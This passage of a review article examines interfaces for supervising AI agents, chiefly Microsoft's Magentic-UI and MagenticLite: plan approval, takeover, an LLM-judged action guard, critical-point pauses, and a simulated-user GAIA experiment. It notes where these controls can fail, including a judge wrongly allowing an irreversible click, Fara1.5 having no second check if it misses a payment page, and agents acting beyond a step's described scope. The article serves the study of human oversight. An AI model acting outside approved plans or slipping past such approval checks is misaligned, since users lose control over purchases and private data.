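# Interfaces for working with autonomous AI agents: interaction patterns, experimental platforms and the evidence on trust and control

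## What changes when software acts on a person's behalf

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a set of files. Most current agents use the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, but a program runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model the task and the current state of its environment, such as the text of a web page or a screenshot. The model produces an instruction, such as a click or a command, and the program carries it out and feeds back the result. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. Coding agents edit and run software in this way. Computer-use agents operate a browser or a desktop by clicking, typing and reading the screen.

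Research on interfaces for agents concerns what the person who set the task should see and decide while the agent works. Experience with chatbots is only partly useful here, because a chatbot answers within seconds and its answer changes nothing until the reader acts on it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experimental agent interface from Microsoft Research, identifies two differences: agents' tasks can take hours, and their actions can have irreversible effects on the world. A wrong click can spend money or expose private data. The two differences also compound, since an early misunderstanding can shape hours of work while the person is doing something else.

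### Where a person can take part

Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who needs a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. The employee types the request, the agent proposes a plan, and the employee corrects the booking link and settles the pick-up spot. While the agent works in the browser, the employee interrupts it and picks a different seat by hand. At payment, the agent asks the employee to enter the card details and approve the booking. Afterwards, the employee reviews the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

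A person can take part before the work, during it, at a risky action, and after it. Designers call a system human-in-the-loop if a person can or must take part at some point while the agent works. The four points catch different errors. A correction before the start avoids wasted time, but it can only fix problems visible in the plan, and no plan will show that the eight o'clock shuttle is full. Such problems come up during the work, so someone has to be watching or the agent has to ask. Approval at the payment page is the last chance to prevent a mistake rather than repair it. A check at the end covers the whole job and may be enough for a written summary, but it comes too late for a non-refundable ticket.

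Being able to edit an agent's plan, take over the browser or refuse a payment doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed that something is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with museum tickets in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A user may have all these controls and still end up with tickets for the wrong day. To spot mistakes, users rely mainly on the trace, the record of the agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots. Traces get long, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that when they are cumbersome, people either put less effort into checking or spend longer on it than the task itself would have taken them.

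### The price of a question

Supervising software takes a person's attention, but software left unsupervised can make errors that nobody sees. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described this trade-off mathematically in his 1999 paper "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces". "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and went ahead with the calendar when it was high. Horvitz derived the thresholds from the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome.

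A stripped-down version of the same reasoning works for agents. Let *e* be the probability that the agent's next action is wrong, *h* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the person. If the person always answers correctly, asking pays whenever

*e* × *h* > *c*.

Irreversible actions should be treated differently from the rest because the harder a mistake is to undo, the smaller the chance of error that justifies asking the user first. Suppose the interruption takes half a minute. If a wrong booking takes an hour to sort out, the question is worth asking once the chance of error passes 1 in 120. If a wrong menu click takes a minute to undo, the chance of error has to pass 1 in 2.

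The rule's main weakness is that it assumes the person always answers correctly. If people catch only a share *s* of the wrong actions they are shown, the condition becomes *s* × *e* × *h* > *c*. For someone who catches one in four, the threshold for the booking rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 30. People also tend to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones, which lowers *s*. An extra question can therefore make all the others less useful, and a rule applied to each question separately doesn't account for this.

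### Trust, reliance and why more is not always better

Trust is what a person believes or feels about how well the agent will do the job, while reliance is the act of accepting its answer or letting its action go ahead. A user in a hurry may rely on an agent without trusting it much. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output or action, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing a correct one. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

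Trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a better interface. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 bookings, of which 80 are right. One group of users reviews them in interface A and another in interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right bookings accepted (of 80) | 70 | 79 |
| Wrong bookings accepted (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
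| All bookings accepted | 75 | 94 |
| Correct decisions by the users | 85 | 84 |

Users of B accept far more bookings and would probably report more trust. They judge about as accurately as users of A but miss three times as many wrong bookings. If a needless rejection wastes five minutes and an unnoticed wrong booking wastes an hour, the errors waste just under six hours with A and about fifteen with B. B would be better if unnoticed wrong bookings wasted little time and needless rejections wasted a lot. Deciding which interface is better therefore requires knowing which errors people make and the consequences of each kind, not just the trust score and overall accuracy.

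The better target is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Reliability varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents, reports that the agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher who expected them to succeed about half the time on every task would trust them too little with the first job and too much with the second.

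The length of a task doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will succeed, either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew only the average success rate could not have told which kind of task they were giving the agent.

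### What earlier research led people to expect

Worries about supervising machines are much older than language models. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do best and what machines do best (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Such a list suggests simply giving each job to whichever is better at it.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained what goes wrong in industrial process control and aircraft cockpits when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades when the machine does the daily work, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. It is also ironic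 to ask an operator to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

Not all of this applies to AI agents. Someone booking a shuttle has no rare skill to lose. But a user who returns to an agent after forty minutes and finds it stuck on an unfamiliar page has to act without knowing how it got there, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to go along with a machine. The Straits Times column mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Driving is very different from reading an agent's trace, so the 30% figure doesn't predict how people will behave with agents. But the experiment makes it hard to assume that a person who can intervene will do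 so.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, "When combinations of humans and AI are useful", which pooled 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people working without AI but "performed significantly worse than the best of humans or AI alone", by a modest margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. Later papers sometimes misquote the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for instance, write that the teams do worse on average than either alone, which is a much stronger claim. If a person alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, an AI system gets 80, and the two together get 75, the team has done worse than the AI but better than the person. This is consistent with the meta-analysis but not with the misquotation.

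Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to show losses on decision tasks and gains on creative tasks. They also showed gains where the person alone outperformed the AI. The finding offers little more than a warning about agents, because the pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before computer-use agents were in general use, and typically had a person weigh a system's advice on a single decision. That task has little in common with stopping a program halfway through a purchase.

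### How long agents now work alone

The best-known figures on what agents can do unaided come from METR. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, crediting the figure to the technology outlet The Information.

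The horizon of "a working week" measures how hard a task is. METR rejects outright the idea that it is the time an agent can be left running, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times in METR's new set of tasks are also mostly estimates, as Faisal notes.

The figures are lower for everyday work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard, an 80% success rate, and argues that agents meet it only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Naam grants that some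 of the difference from METR's figures is a matter of definition, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an insider would be quicker. Whichever measure is used, failure is still common on work of a few hours, and this is what matters for interface design. Failure can also be hard to see, because TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments which look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

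The Russian technology site iXBT reports, from the same OpenAI data, that agent working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). That is over 45 hours of agent work a day, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours could spend about ten minutes on each hour of it. OpenAI's researchers are not typical users, but they already cannot watch all their agents' work continuously, and an interface has to help them choose what to check.

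### A list of open problems

In December 2024 Gagan Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, listed twelve communication challenges for such interfaces in "Challenges in Human-Agent Communication". One group concerns what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, the preferences to respect along the way, and what to do differently next time. Another concerns what the agent must convey to the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has reached the goal. The third group applies to communication in both directions and includes how much detail to give and which past interactions to take into account.

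In the shuttle example, the employee has to tell the agent which pick-up spot they prefer, the approval request shows them what the agent is about to do, and the final check is to see whether it reached the goal. Bansal and colleagues mapped twelve problems but did not test solutions, so their list doesn't show which problem causes the most harm or which one an interface can do most to reduce. Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI to study those questions with a working agent.

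## How Magentic-UI lets a person plan, steer and stop an agent

Magentic-UI is a web application in which a user gives tasks to an agent and works on them with it. Microsoft Research launched it in May 2025 with the post *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, and the research paper followed in July. The left side of the screen lists the user's tasks, the middle holds the conversation with the agent, and the right shows the agent's browser live. The user can also click and type in that browser.

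Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the system with a shuttle booking that involves every part of it, from the first typed request to a plan saved for the next trip.

### A team with the user in it

Magentic-UI divides the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. The Orchestrator talks to the user, writes the plan, assigns the steps and tracks progress. WebSurfer operates the browser. Coder writes and runs Python or shell commands, and can make up to three attempts to fix code that fails. FileSurfer finds, converts and reads documents. Developers can add more agents that connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving language models access to tools.

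Most of this comes from Magentic-One, an earlier Microsoft system that worked without human help. Magentic-UI mainly adds the user to the team, under the name UserProxy. The Orchestrator can give UserProxy a step just as it would give one to Coder, and it treats whatever the user types as UserProxy's reply. In the shuttle example, it can leave the card details to the employee.

The Orchestrator uses a short, plain-English description of each team member to decide who should do what. In the user's description, they share WebSurfer's browser and can solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), but cannot write or run code. The same wording applies to every user, including professional programmers. Under this description, the Orchestrator may ask the user to clarify the task or to help if it is stuck, but should do its best with the other agents first.

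Asking for help is therefore an ordinary step in the program. The drawback is that the same language model decides both which tool to use and whether a question is worth the user's time.

### Agreeing on the plan

After the employee types the request, the Orchestrator first judges whether it is clear enough to plan. A bare "book a flight" leads to a question, and a request for synonyms gets an immediate answer. For most other tasks the Orchestrator writes a plan, sometimes after a web search. A plan is a list of steps, and each step has three fields: the agent, a title and the details. In this format, a plan for the shuttle could look like this:

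| Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find tomorrow's shuttles | Open the booking page and list the morning departures |
| WebSurfer | Reserve a seat | Choose the eight o'clock shuttle from the north entrance and go to the payment page |
| UserProxy | Pay | Enter the card details |

The employee can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or type a comment and let the Orchestrator revise the plan. They can do this as many times as they like. The plan runs only after they press the accept button or type "accept".

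Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning. They hypothesize that time spent on the plan saves more time later and makes success more likely, for four reasons. A plan can expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends an hour acting on it. The user may know something the agent doesn't, for instance that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells the charger for their laptop. The user may also be better at planning in the task's field. And once the user and the agent have agreed on the steps, a progress bar may be enough to follow the work, so the user can watch less closely.

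The last of these reasons assumes that the agent sticks to the plan, which the plan's format makes hard to guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as Python programs, which can express any condition or repetition, but chose plain sentences without branches or parallel steps because most users would struggle to read code. An employee who wants the nine o'clock shuttle if the eight o'clock is full can write that into the details of a step, but must rely on the language model to follow it. The plans are also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. A two-step plan can show that the agent is heading for the wrong website, but it leaves most smaller choices open.

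### Carrying it out

Magentic-UI works through an accepted plan in a loop. In each round the Orchestrator fills in what Mozannar and colleagues call a progress ledger. The ledger records whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs changing, with a reason for each answer. It also contains the next instruction, the name of the agent that should carry it out, and a summary of the information gathered so far. The program then acts on the ledger:

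1. If the plan needs changing, the Orchestrator writes a new one and waits for the user to approve it.
2. If the plan still holds and the current step is complete, the program moves on to the next step. After the last step, the Orchestrator writes the final answer.
3. If there is work left, the program sends the instruction to the chosen agent, waits for the result and starts another round.

Suppose the eight o'clock shuttle is full. The Orchestrator may revise the plan to use the nine o'clock shuttle and show it to the employee, who can reject it. Or it may keep the plan and send the employee a question. But WebSurfer can perform several actions per instruction, so it might also pick the nine o'clock shuttle on its own before the Orchestrator does either.

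Mozannar and colleagues write that agents often do more within a step than its description covers, and that they can change course during a step without going back to the Orchestrator. A user who accepts a plan therefore approves the general route but leaves many individual decisions to the agent. The Orchestrator also determines when a step is complete. If it marks one complete by mistake, the program moves on without asking the user.

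### Taking over and handing back

Magentic-UI handles such problems through co-tasking, in which the person and the agent pass control back and forth while the task runs. If the employee presses a pause button or clicks into the browser, the agent stops and hands over control. They can then choose another seat, tell the agent what they changed, and let it continue.

Magentic-UI animates the agent's next action in the browser view, so the user can see where it is about to click and decide whether to step in. The conversation panel groups actions by step and collapses them once the step is complete. This keeps the panel short, but someone who comes back later has to expand the steps to see what the agent did.

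The agent can also interrupt the user, for instance when a CAPTCHA blocks the page or a shop has run out of the product they wanted. The hypothesis behind co-tasking is that people and agents are good at different things and can do more together if switching between them is easy. A CAPTCHA that may stop the agent completely takes the user a few seconds. When a product is out of stock, the agent may be able to order a substitute, but only the user knows whether they would want it.

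### The action guard

The action guard checks every action in two stages before an agent carries it out, so it doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem, as plans and interruptions do.

Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe", and scrolling is "never". The user has to accept or deny "always" actions, while "never" actions go ahead immediately. For "maybe" actions, a language model judges whether a human should approve the action, based on the proposed action and the history of the task.

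The judge's prompt lists four reasons to involve the user, any one of which is enough: the action could affect someone's safety or security, it would be hard to undo, it could affect data, privacy or the state of the system, or it could affect other people. The prompt requires approval for submitting a form, sending an e-mail, making a purchase or typing sensitive information, but not for harmless search queries. If it is unclear whether an action needs approval, the judge should request it.

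Opening the details of a departure and paying for a seat are both clicks, so both are labelled "maybe" and only the judge can tell them apart. The same is true of most important actions on a website, such as placing an order or cancelling a subscription. The labels mainly save time on obviously safe actions, and protection depends largely on the judge. If the judge wrongly allows a click, the user finds out afterwards or not at all. Mozannar and colleagues tested the guard together with the system's other safeguards, so their results don't give an error rate for the judge alone.

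The judge's criteria also cover only part of the rule *e* × *h* > *c*. They cover *h*, the harm an action could do, but not *e*, the probability that the action is a mistake. The employee therefore has to approve a payment for exactly the seat they asked for, while a click on the wrong pick-up spot can go through because it is easy to change. This is reasonable if language models are bad at estimating their own errors, but it means the employee will have to approve some actions that are almost certainly right.

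The prompt also doesn't include *c*, the burden of an interruption. Magentic-UI leaves that judgment to the user, who can change how often the system needs approval. Microsoft Research describes the strictest setting as requiring permission for every click.

Other safeguards limit what an agent can do even with approval. The browser and the code run in Docker containers, which are sealed-off environments on the user's computer, and the browser starts without saved passwords or logins. The user can also list allowed websites, and the agent needs permission to visit any other. These measures cause interruptions, because an agent without saved logins has to call the user whenever a site requires an account.

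### After the task, and alongside it

After the last step, the employee gets a written answer and any files the agent has made. They can check the result by going through the recorded actions and screenshots or by asking follow-up questions. Mozannar and colleagues call this answer verification. Magentic-UI answers a follow-up question immediately if it already has the information, and otherwise writes a new plan to find it. The idea is that some results, such as a booking, can't be judged from the answer alone.

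Asking follow-up questions is quicker than reading the trace, but the answers come from the same models that did the work. If WebSurfer misread the date on a booking page, the Orchestrator may repeat the wrong date as fact, so a screenshot of the booking confirmation is better evidence.

If the task went well, the employee can press a button to save the procedure. A language model then reads the whole record of the task, including the employee's corrections, and condenses it into a new plan. The model is instructed to use as few steps as possible, keep useful web addresses and button names, and leave out the final answer. The plan goes into a gallery where the employee can edit it, run it again or attach it to a similar task. Magentic-UI suggests matching plans while the user types, and an optional setting lets the Orchestrator look for them by itself.

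Mozannar and colleagues call this memory. They hypothesize that users expect an agent that has completed a task once to be able to do it again, especially if they put effort into helping it. In the shuttle example, the employee would have to correct the booking link only once. Retrieving a saved plan can also be about three times as fast as writing a new one, according to preliminary tests by Microsoft Research. But the system saves only procedures, so it would not remember that the employee prefers window seats unless a saved plan included that preference.

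The sixth mechanism is multi-tasking. While the agent books the shuttle, the employee can start another session and have a second team of agents summarise new research papers. In the left-hand panel, a red circle marks tasks that need the user, a spinning circle marks those in progress, and a green tick marks those with an answer ready. Mozannar and colleagues argue that agents can be worth using even if they are worse than people at a task, because a user can easily start many of them and each can reduce the user's work. They say the main limit is how well people can supervise all these agents.

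The red circle only partly helps with this, because it looks the same whether an agent is waiting for comments on a plan, an answer to a question or permission to pay. The user has to open each session to see which request is urgent. The problem grows with longer tasks. In October 2025 Microsoft Research added SentinelStep, which lets an agent watch for an e-mail or a price drop for hours or days. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* explains that SentinelStep does this by adjusting how often the agent checks and limiting how much of the task's history the model has to handle. By the time such an agent needs an answer, the user may well have forgotten about it.

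### Using it for experiments

Microsoft publishes Magentic-UI's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Researchers can swap the language model, add agents or rewrite the interface. The program stores conversations in a database and regularly saves the agents' state, so experimenters have a record of each session.

More important for experiments, they can switch off co-planning, co-tasking and the action guard separately. Without co-planning, the agent starts without approval of its plan. Without co-tasking, the user is no longer part of the team, so the Orchestrator can't ask them anything. Without the action guard, every action goes ahead automatically. A researcher could give the same tasks to eight groups of people, one for each combination of settings, and find out, for example, whether approving the plan makes approving the actions less useful. Comparing Magentic-UI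 with a different product couldn't show this, because the two would differ in many other ways.

The repository also includes code that runs the system on four public sets of test tasks and scores the results. To test the interactive features, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the person with a language model that simulates a user.

Mozannar and colleagues also treat the user's description in the team as a parameter researchers can vary. Changing a few sentences in it changes how readily the Orchestrator turns to the user. One version could tell the Orchestrator to try everything else first, and another could tell it to ask whenever a choice affects the price. It is hard to know which version is better because, as they acknowledge, they have no ground truth for when an interruption is right. They arrived at their own wording by informally trying out the system.

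They contrast this with research on classifiers that can pass difficult cases to a human, such as a program that reads medical scans. If each scan in the training data comes with a correct diagnosis, developers can calculate when handing a case over would have prevented an error. Nobody has such a record for the full shuttle. Whether the agent should have asked depends on how much the employee minds arriving an hour later and on what they were doing when the question came.

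Mozannar and colleagues suggest that simulated users could help choose the wording. Tests with simulated users can show how many more tasks the agent completes if it asks more often, but not how much the interruptions disrupt people, because simulated users have no other work to return to. Measuring that disruption would require studies with people.

### MagenticLite: the same controls with smaller models

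In May 2026 Microsoft released a successor to Magentic-UI, called MagenticLite. Magentic-UI is still on a separate branch of MagenticLite's code repository. It works best with large commercial models, which run in data centres, and it sends them screenshots of the browser, including anything the user has typed there. MagenticLite works with two models small enough to run on the user's own hardware, so this data can stay on that hardware.

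The planning model, MagenticBrain, has 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also writes code and handles files, which Magentic-UI left to separate agents. For browser tasks, it calls Fara1.5, a family of computer-use models with 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters.

In the talk *MagenticLite*, by Behl, Shi and Mozannar, Shi demonstrates this by giving the agent a folder of notes from a conference and asking for a document on what has changed since. The agent reads the notes, makes a to-do list, searches the web and writes the document. Shi then tells it to e-mail the document to a colleague and turns to other work. When the agent reaches the e-mail account's login page, it notifies Shi, who takes over the browser and logs in. The agent then writes the e-mail and can send it.

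Co-tasking remains much as it was in Magentic-UI. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* lists three features kept from the older system: users can see the agent's reasoning and actions, they can take direct control, and they have to approve actions at critical points. Browser sessions and code now run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps them separate from the user's own system.

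The editable plan is not on that list. MagenticLite plans step by step, choosing each action based on the last result. Microsoft Research says this makes the agent more flexible, because it can correct its course more smoothly during a long task. A diagram of the new interface shows a chat, a live browser, approvals and files, but no plan editor. This may well be an improvement in the case of the full shuttle, because the agent never had a fixed plan that could go wrong. But the user also has less to correct at the start, when corrections take the least effort. Three of the four benefits that Mozannar and colleagues expected from co-planning depend on the user seeing the plan before the work begins, and the fourth needs a list of steps to measure progress against.

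Microsoft Research also redesigned the chat and browser views so that users can follow the agent's actions and step in more easily. It says that recent user studies guided the changes. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also mentions internal studies in which users had smoother interactions and better control over their tasks. Neither publication gives the number of participants or any measurements, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was or which change produced it.

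### Critical points

A critical point is a step at which the agent should stop and consult the user. Fara-7B, the browser model that Microsoft released in November 2025, never went past one. It could fill in an order form, but the user had to submit it. Fara1.5 can complete the task once the user gives permission. Microsoft Research says it made this change based on real use, to keep important pauses without blocking useful work such as filling in forms.

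Awadallah and colleagues define the new behaviour with three yes-or-no conditions. Has the user authorised the irreversible action? Have they given all the details of the task? Have they supplied the necessary personal information? This makes eight possible cases, four of which show the pattern:

| Request | What is missing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Book me a flight | Travel details, personal information, permission | Ask for the information, fill in the form, ask for permission, then submit |
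| Register me for this workshop, with name, e-mail and phone number | Permission | Fill in the form, ask for permission, then submit |
| Book me a flight, and you may complete the purchase | Travel details, personal information | Ask for the information, fill in the form, then submit |
| Fill out this contact form with my details and submit it | Nothing | Fill in the form and submit it without a pause |

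Permission given in the first message therefore removes the final check. That makes sense for a contact form but is riskier for the flight, because the user has agreed to buy before choosing a date or seeing a price. Answering questions along the way gives the user some chance to object, but the agent doesn't have to show the total before it pays. Magentic-UI's action guard would normally stop the agent at the payment button to get the user's approval.

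Magentic-UI also has a separate guard that examines whatever the agent proposes, whereas Fara1.5 itself has to decide when to ask the user, which is a built-in action like clicking, typing or scrolling. It learned when to ask from examples in which a larger model, GPT-5.4, carried out practice tasks with a simulated user. A language model checked whether GPT-5.4 had behaved as the three conditions require, and Awadallah and colleagues discarded every run that crossed a critical point without approval. They didn't let GPT-5.4 buy things or send messages on real websites, so they built six imitation sites, including an e-mail service and a calendar, where it could practise actions that would be irreversible on a real site and they could reset everything afterwards.

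MagenticLite still has a separate check for critical actions in code, but for forms, payments and logins, Microsoft Research's diagram places the detection inside Fara1.5. If the model doesn't recognise a payment page as a critical point, the diagram shows no second check to catch the mistake.

It's hard to say how well Fara1.5 recognises them. Awadallah and colleagues report that all three sizes of the model stop before irreversible actions about as often as Fara-7B did, but they don't give the rate in the text. The result suggests that the new ability to finish a purchase hasn't made the model more likely to take such actions without stopping first. It doesn't show that the model now asks fewer needless questions, which was the other purpose of the recalibration.

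The ordinary test scores don't help with this either, because no user takes part in the tests. Whenever Fara1.5 asks a question, the test program sends a standard reply telling it to carry on without inventing information or crossing a critical point. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular websites, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeds 63.4% of the time and the largest model 72.3%.

The older design has one practical advantage for researchers, who can edit a few sentences in a description or prompt to change when Magentic-UI involves the user. In MagenticLite, they can intercept the questions Fara1.5 asks, as the test program does, but changing when it asks them may require retraining the model.

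## What simulated and real users did with Magentic-UI

Microsoft Research published some first results when it launched Magentic-UI in May 2025, and Mozannar and colleagues gave a fuller account in the July paper. They had run the experiments that spring with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Both are far behind today's models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The experiments are still useful for learning how much a user contributes to an agent's work and what people think of the controls. For the first question, the researchers had a language model play the user on 162 test tasks. For the second, they watched 12 people work with the system for an hour.

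### A benchmark with a user added

The 162 tasks came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants that are laborious but not conceptually difficult. For one question, an assistant has to find the number that Tropicos, a botanical database, gives to an order of fungi, then do a short calculation to get the check digit that number would have as an ISBN-10, the older kind of book number. Every question has one brief correct answer, so a program can score the results.

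*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the person who wrote each question also recorded the answer, the tools they had needed and the steps they had taken. Two other people then answered the question independently. If the three answers differed, the researchers repaired the question or dropped it. The checkers answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

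Agents normally work on GAIA alone. Mozannar and colleagues added a simulated user that had no tools and was instructed to behave as a person would. It commented on the plan before the work began and replied if the agents got stuck and asked for help. If the agents ended without an answer, the simulated user gave one itself.

The researchers tried two versions of the simulated user. In the first, o4-mini played the user while GPT-4o, a weaker model, ran the agents. In the second, GPT-4o did both jobs, but the simulated user could read the question writer's notes, including the steps to the solution. These notes often contain the answer, so the researchers tuned the prompt to make the simulated user give hints instead of revealing it.

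| Setup | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With o4-mini as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had the notes | 51.9% | 10% |
| People without AI | 92% | – |

With the notes, the success rate rose by 21.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 71%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error is about five points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The 12.3-point gain with o4-mini is less certain because it is only a little over two standard errors.

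When the agents asked for help, they did so only once or twice per task on average. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light feedback can help agents do better than they would alone, at a fraction of the cost of having people do the tasks by hand.

### Where the extra correct answers came from

The agents solved about 49 of the 162 tasks alone and 84 with the simulated user who had the notes, a gain of about 35. But in 18% of tasks, about 29, the final answer came from the simulated user. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were right. If most were, much of the gain came from the user answering the question rather than from the agents working better with guidance.

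The simulated user also gave the answer away by accident in 6% of the tasks where the agents produced a final answer, or about eight tasks. If all eight leaks and all 29 supplied answers had turned a failure into a success, they would more than account for the whole gain. Their share of the gain is probably smaller, because the agents would have solved some of these tasks anyway and the notes don't always contain the answer. Still, the published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from guidance.

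Real users may also finish a job themselves when an agent gives up. That is an advantage of having a person involved, but the total effort then has to include the person's work.

Help during the work can explain less than half of the improvement. The agents asked the user with the notes for help in about 16 tasks, so at least 19 of the extra successes came in tasks where they didn't ask for help. With o4-mini as the user, they asked in seven tasks and solved about 20 more than they had alone. The remaining gains must have come from comments on the plan, answers supplied at the end, or luck. Comments on the plan may have contributed a lot, but the experiment used co-planning and co-tasking together. Magentic-UI's settings allow another run with only one of them, which would have separated their effects.

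The agents also made few requests because they often didn't ask when they needed help. Even when the user had notes with the steps to the solution, 78 tasks ended without a correct answer, and in at least 62 of those the agents never asked for help. One likely reason is the instruction to try the other agents before turning to the user. Another is that GAIA gives no feedback on whether an answer is right, so an agent that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one finishes without asking. Mozannar and colleagues contrast this with WebGames, a set of browser puzzles in which the page displays a password once the agent succeeds. There the agents don't stop until they have the password, and they revised their plans in 52.9% of tasks, roughly as often as they failed.

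The gain with o4-mini could also come from the better model rather than from the exchange with a user. Magentic-UI running entirely on o4-mini, with no user, scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test set of 300 questions, almost the same as the 42.6% that the GPT-4o agents reached with o4-mini as their user. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares many models on the same benchmarks, reports 54.5% and 58.2% for o4-mini working alone in a different agent system, depending on how much reasoning it did. Both scores are on the validation set, from which the 162 tasks came, and are higher than the agents achieved with either simulated user. These comparisons are inexact because the questions or the systems differ, but they suggest that changing the agents' model could have helped as much as adding a user.

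### Is the gain a lower bound?

Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback. They argue that real users can step in at any time and offer any kind of input, whereas the simulated user contributed only when the system prompted it.

GAIA's design gives this argument some support. Its questions leave little for a user to clarify, because the question writers removed every ambiguity they could find. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a user would ask an under-specified question. An agent booking a hotel needs to know the user's budget and taste, which it can't look up, whereas neither matters when it computes the check digit of a database number. A test with tasks like hotel booking might well show a larger benefit.

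But the result is a lower bound only if real users would use the same opportunities at least as well, and there are reasons to doubt this. People rarely have a written solution to a task they hand over. They may accept a plan without reading it, give bad advice, or be busy elsewhere when the agent needs them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less. The experiment shows that Magentic-UI's agents can benefit from a well-informed user, but real users might help more or less than the simulated ones did.

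No one measured how much effort the help would take from a person, either. That effort matters because people get 92% of GAIA questions right without an agent. Someone who handed the questions over and helped exactly as the better simulated user did would get about 52%. Whether handing them over is worthwhile depends on how long the questions take by hand, and how long it takes to read the plans, reply to requests and find out which answers are wrong. Mozannar and colleagues say in their limitations section that they did not measure productivity, and that doing so would take long-term controlled trials of people working with and without the system. Microsoft Research called the experiment a "preliminary automated evaluation" when it launched the platform.

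Repeating the experiment on GAIA would now tell researchers very little, because a simulated user can add almost nothing to an agent that already gets nearly everything right. The top entry on GAIA's leaderboard reached 93.36% on the test set in June 2026, slightly above the human score, and the organisers have closed the validation leaderboard as "no longer informative". A new experiment would need harder questions, or tasks whose right answer depends on what the user wants.

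### Twelve people, three tasks at once

For the study with real users, the researchers recruited 12 employees of a large technology company. In the previous month, ten of them had used a research agent and six a computer-use agent, but none had used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration and a practice task, they ran three tasks at the same time:

- order a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown;
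- find all the tuna appetisers on the website Just One Cookbook and save them in an alphabetical table with links;
- work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it went four times a year.

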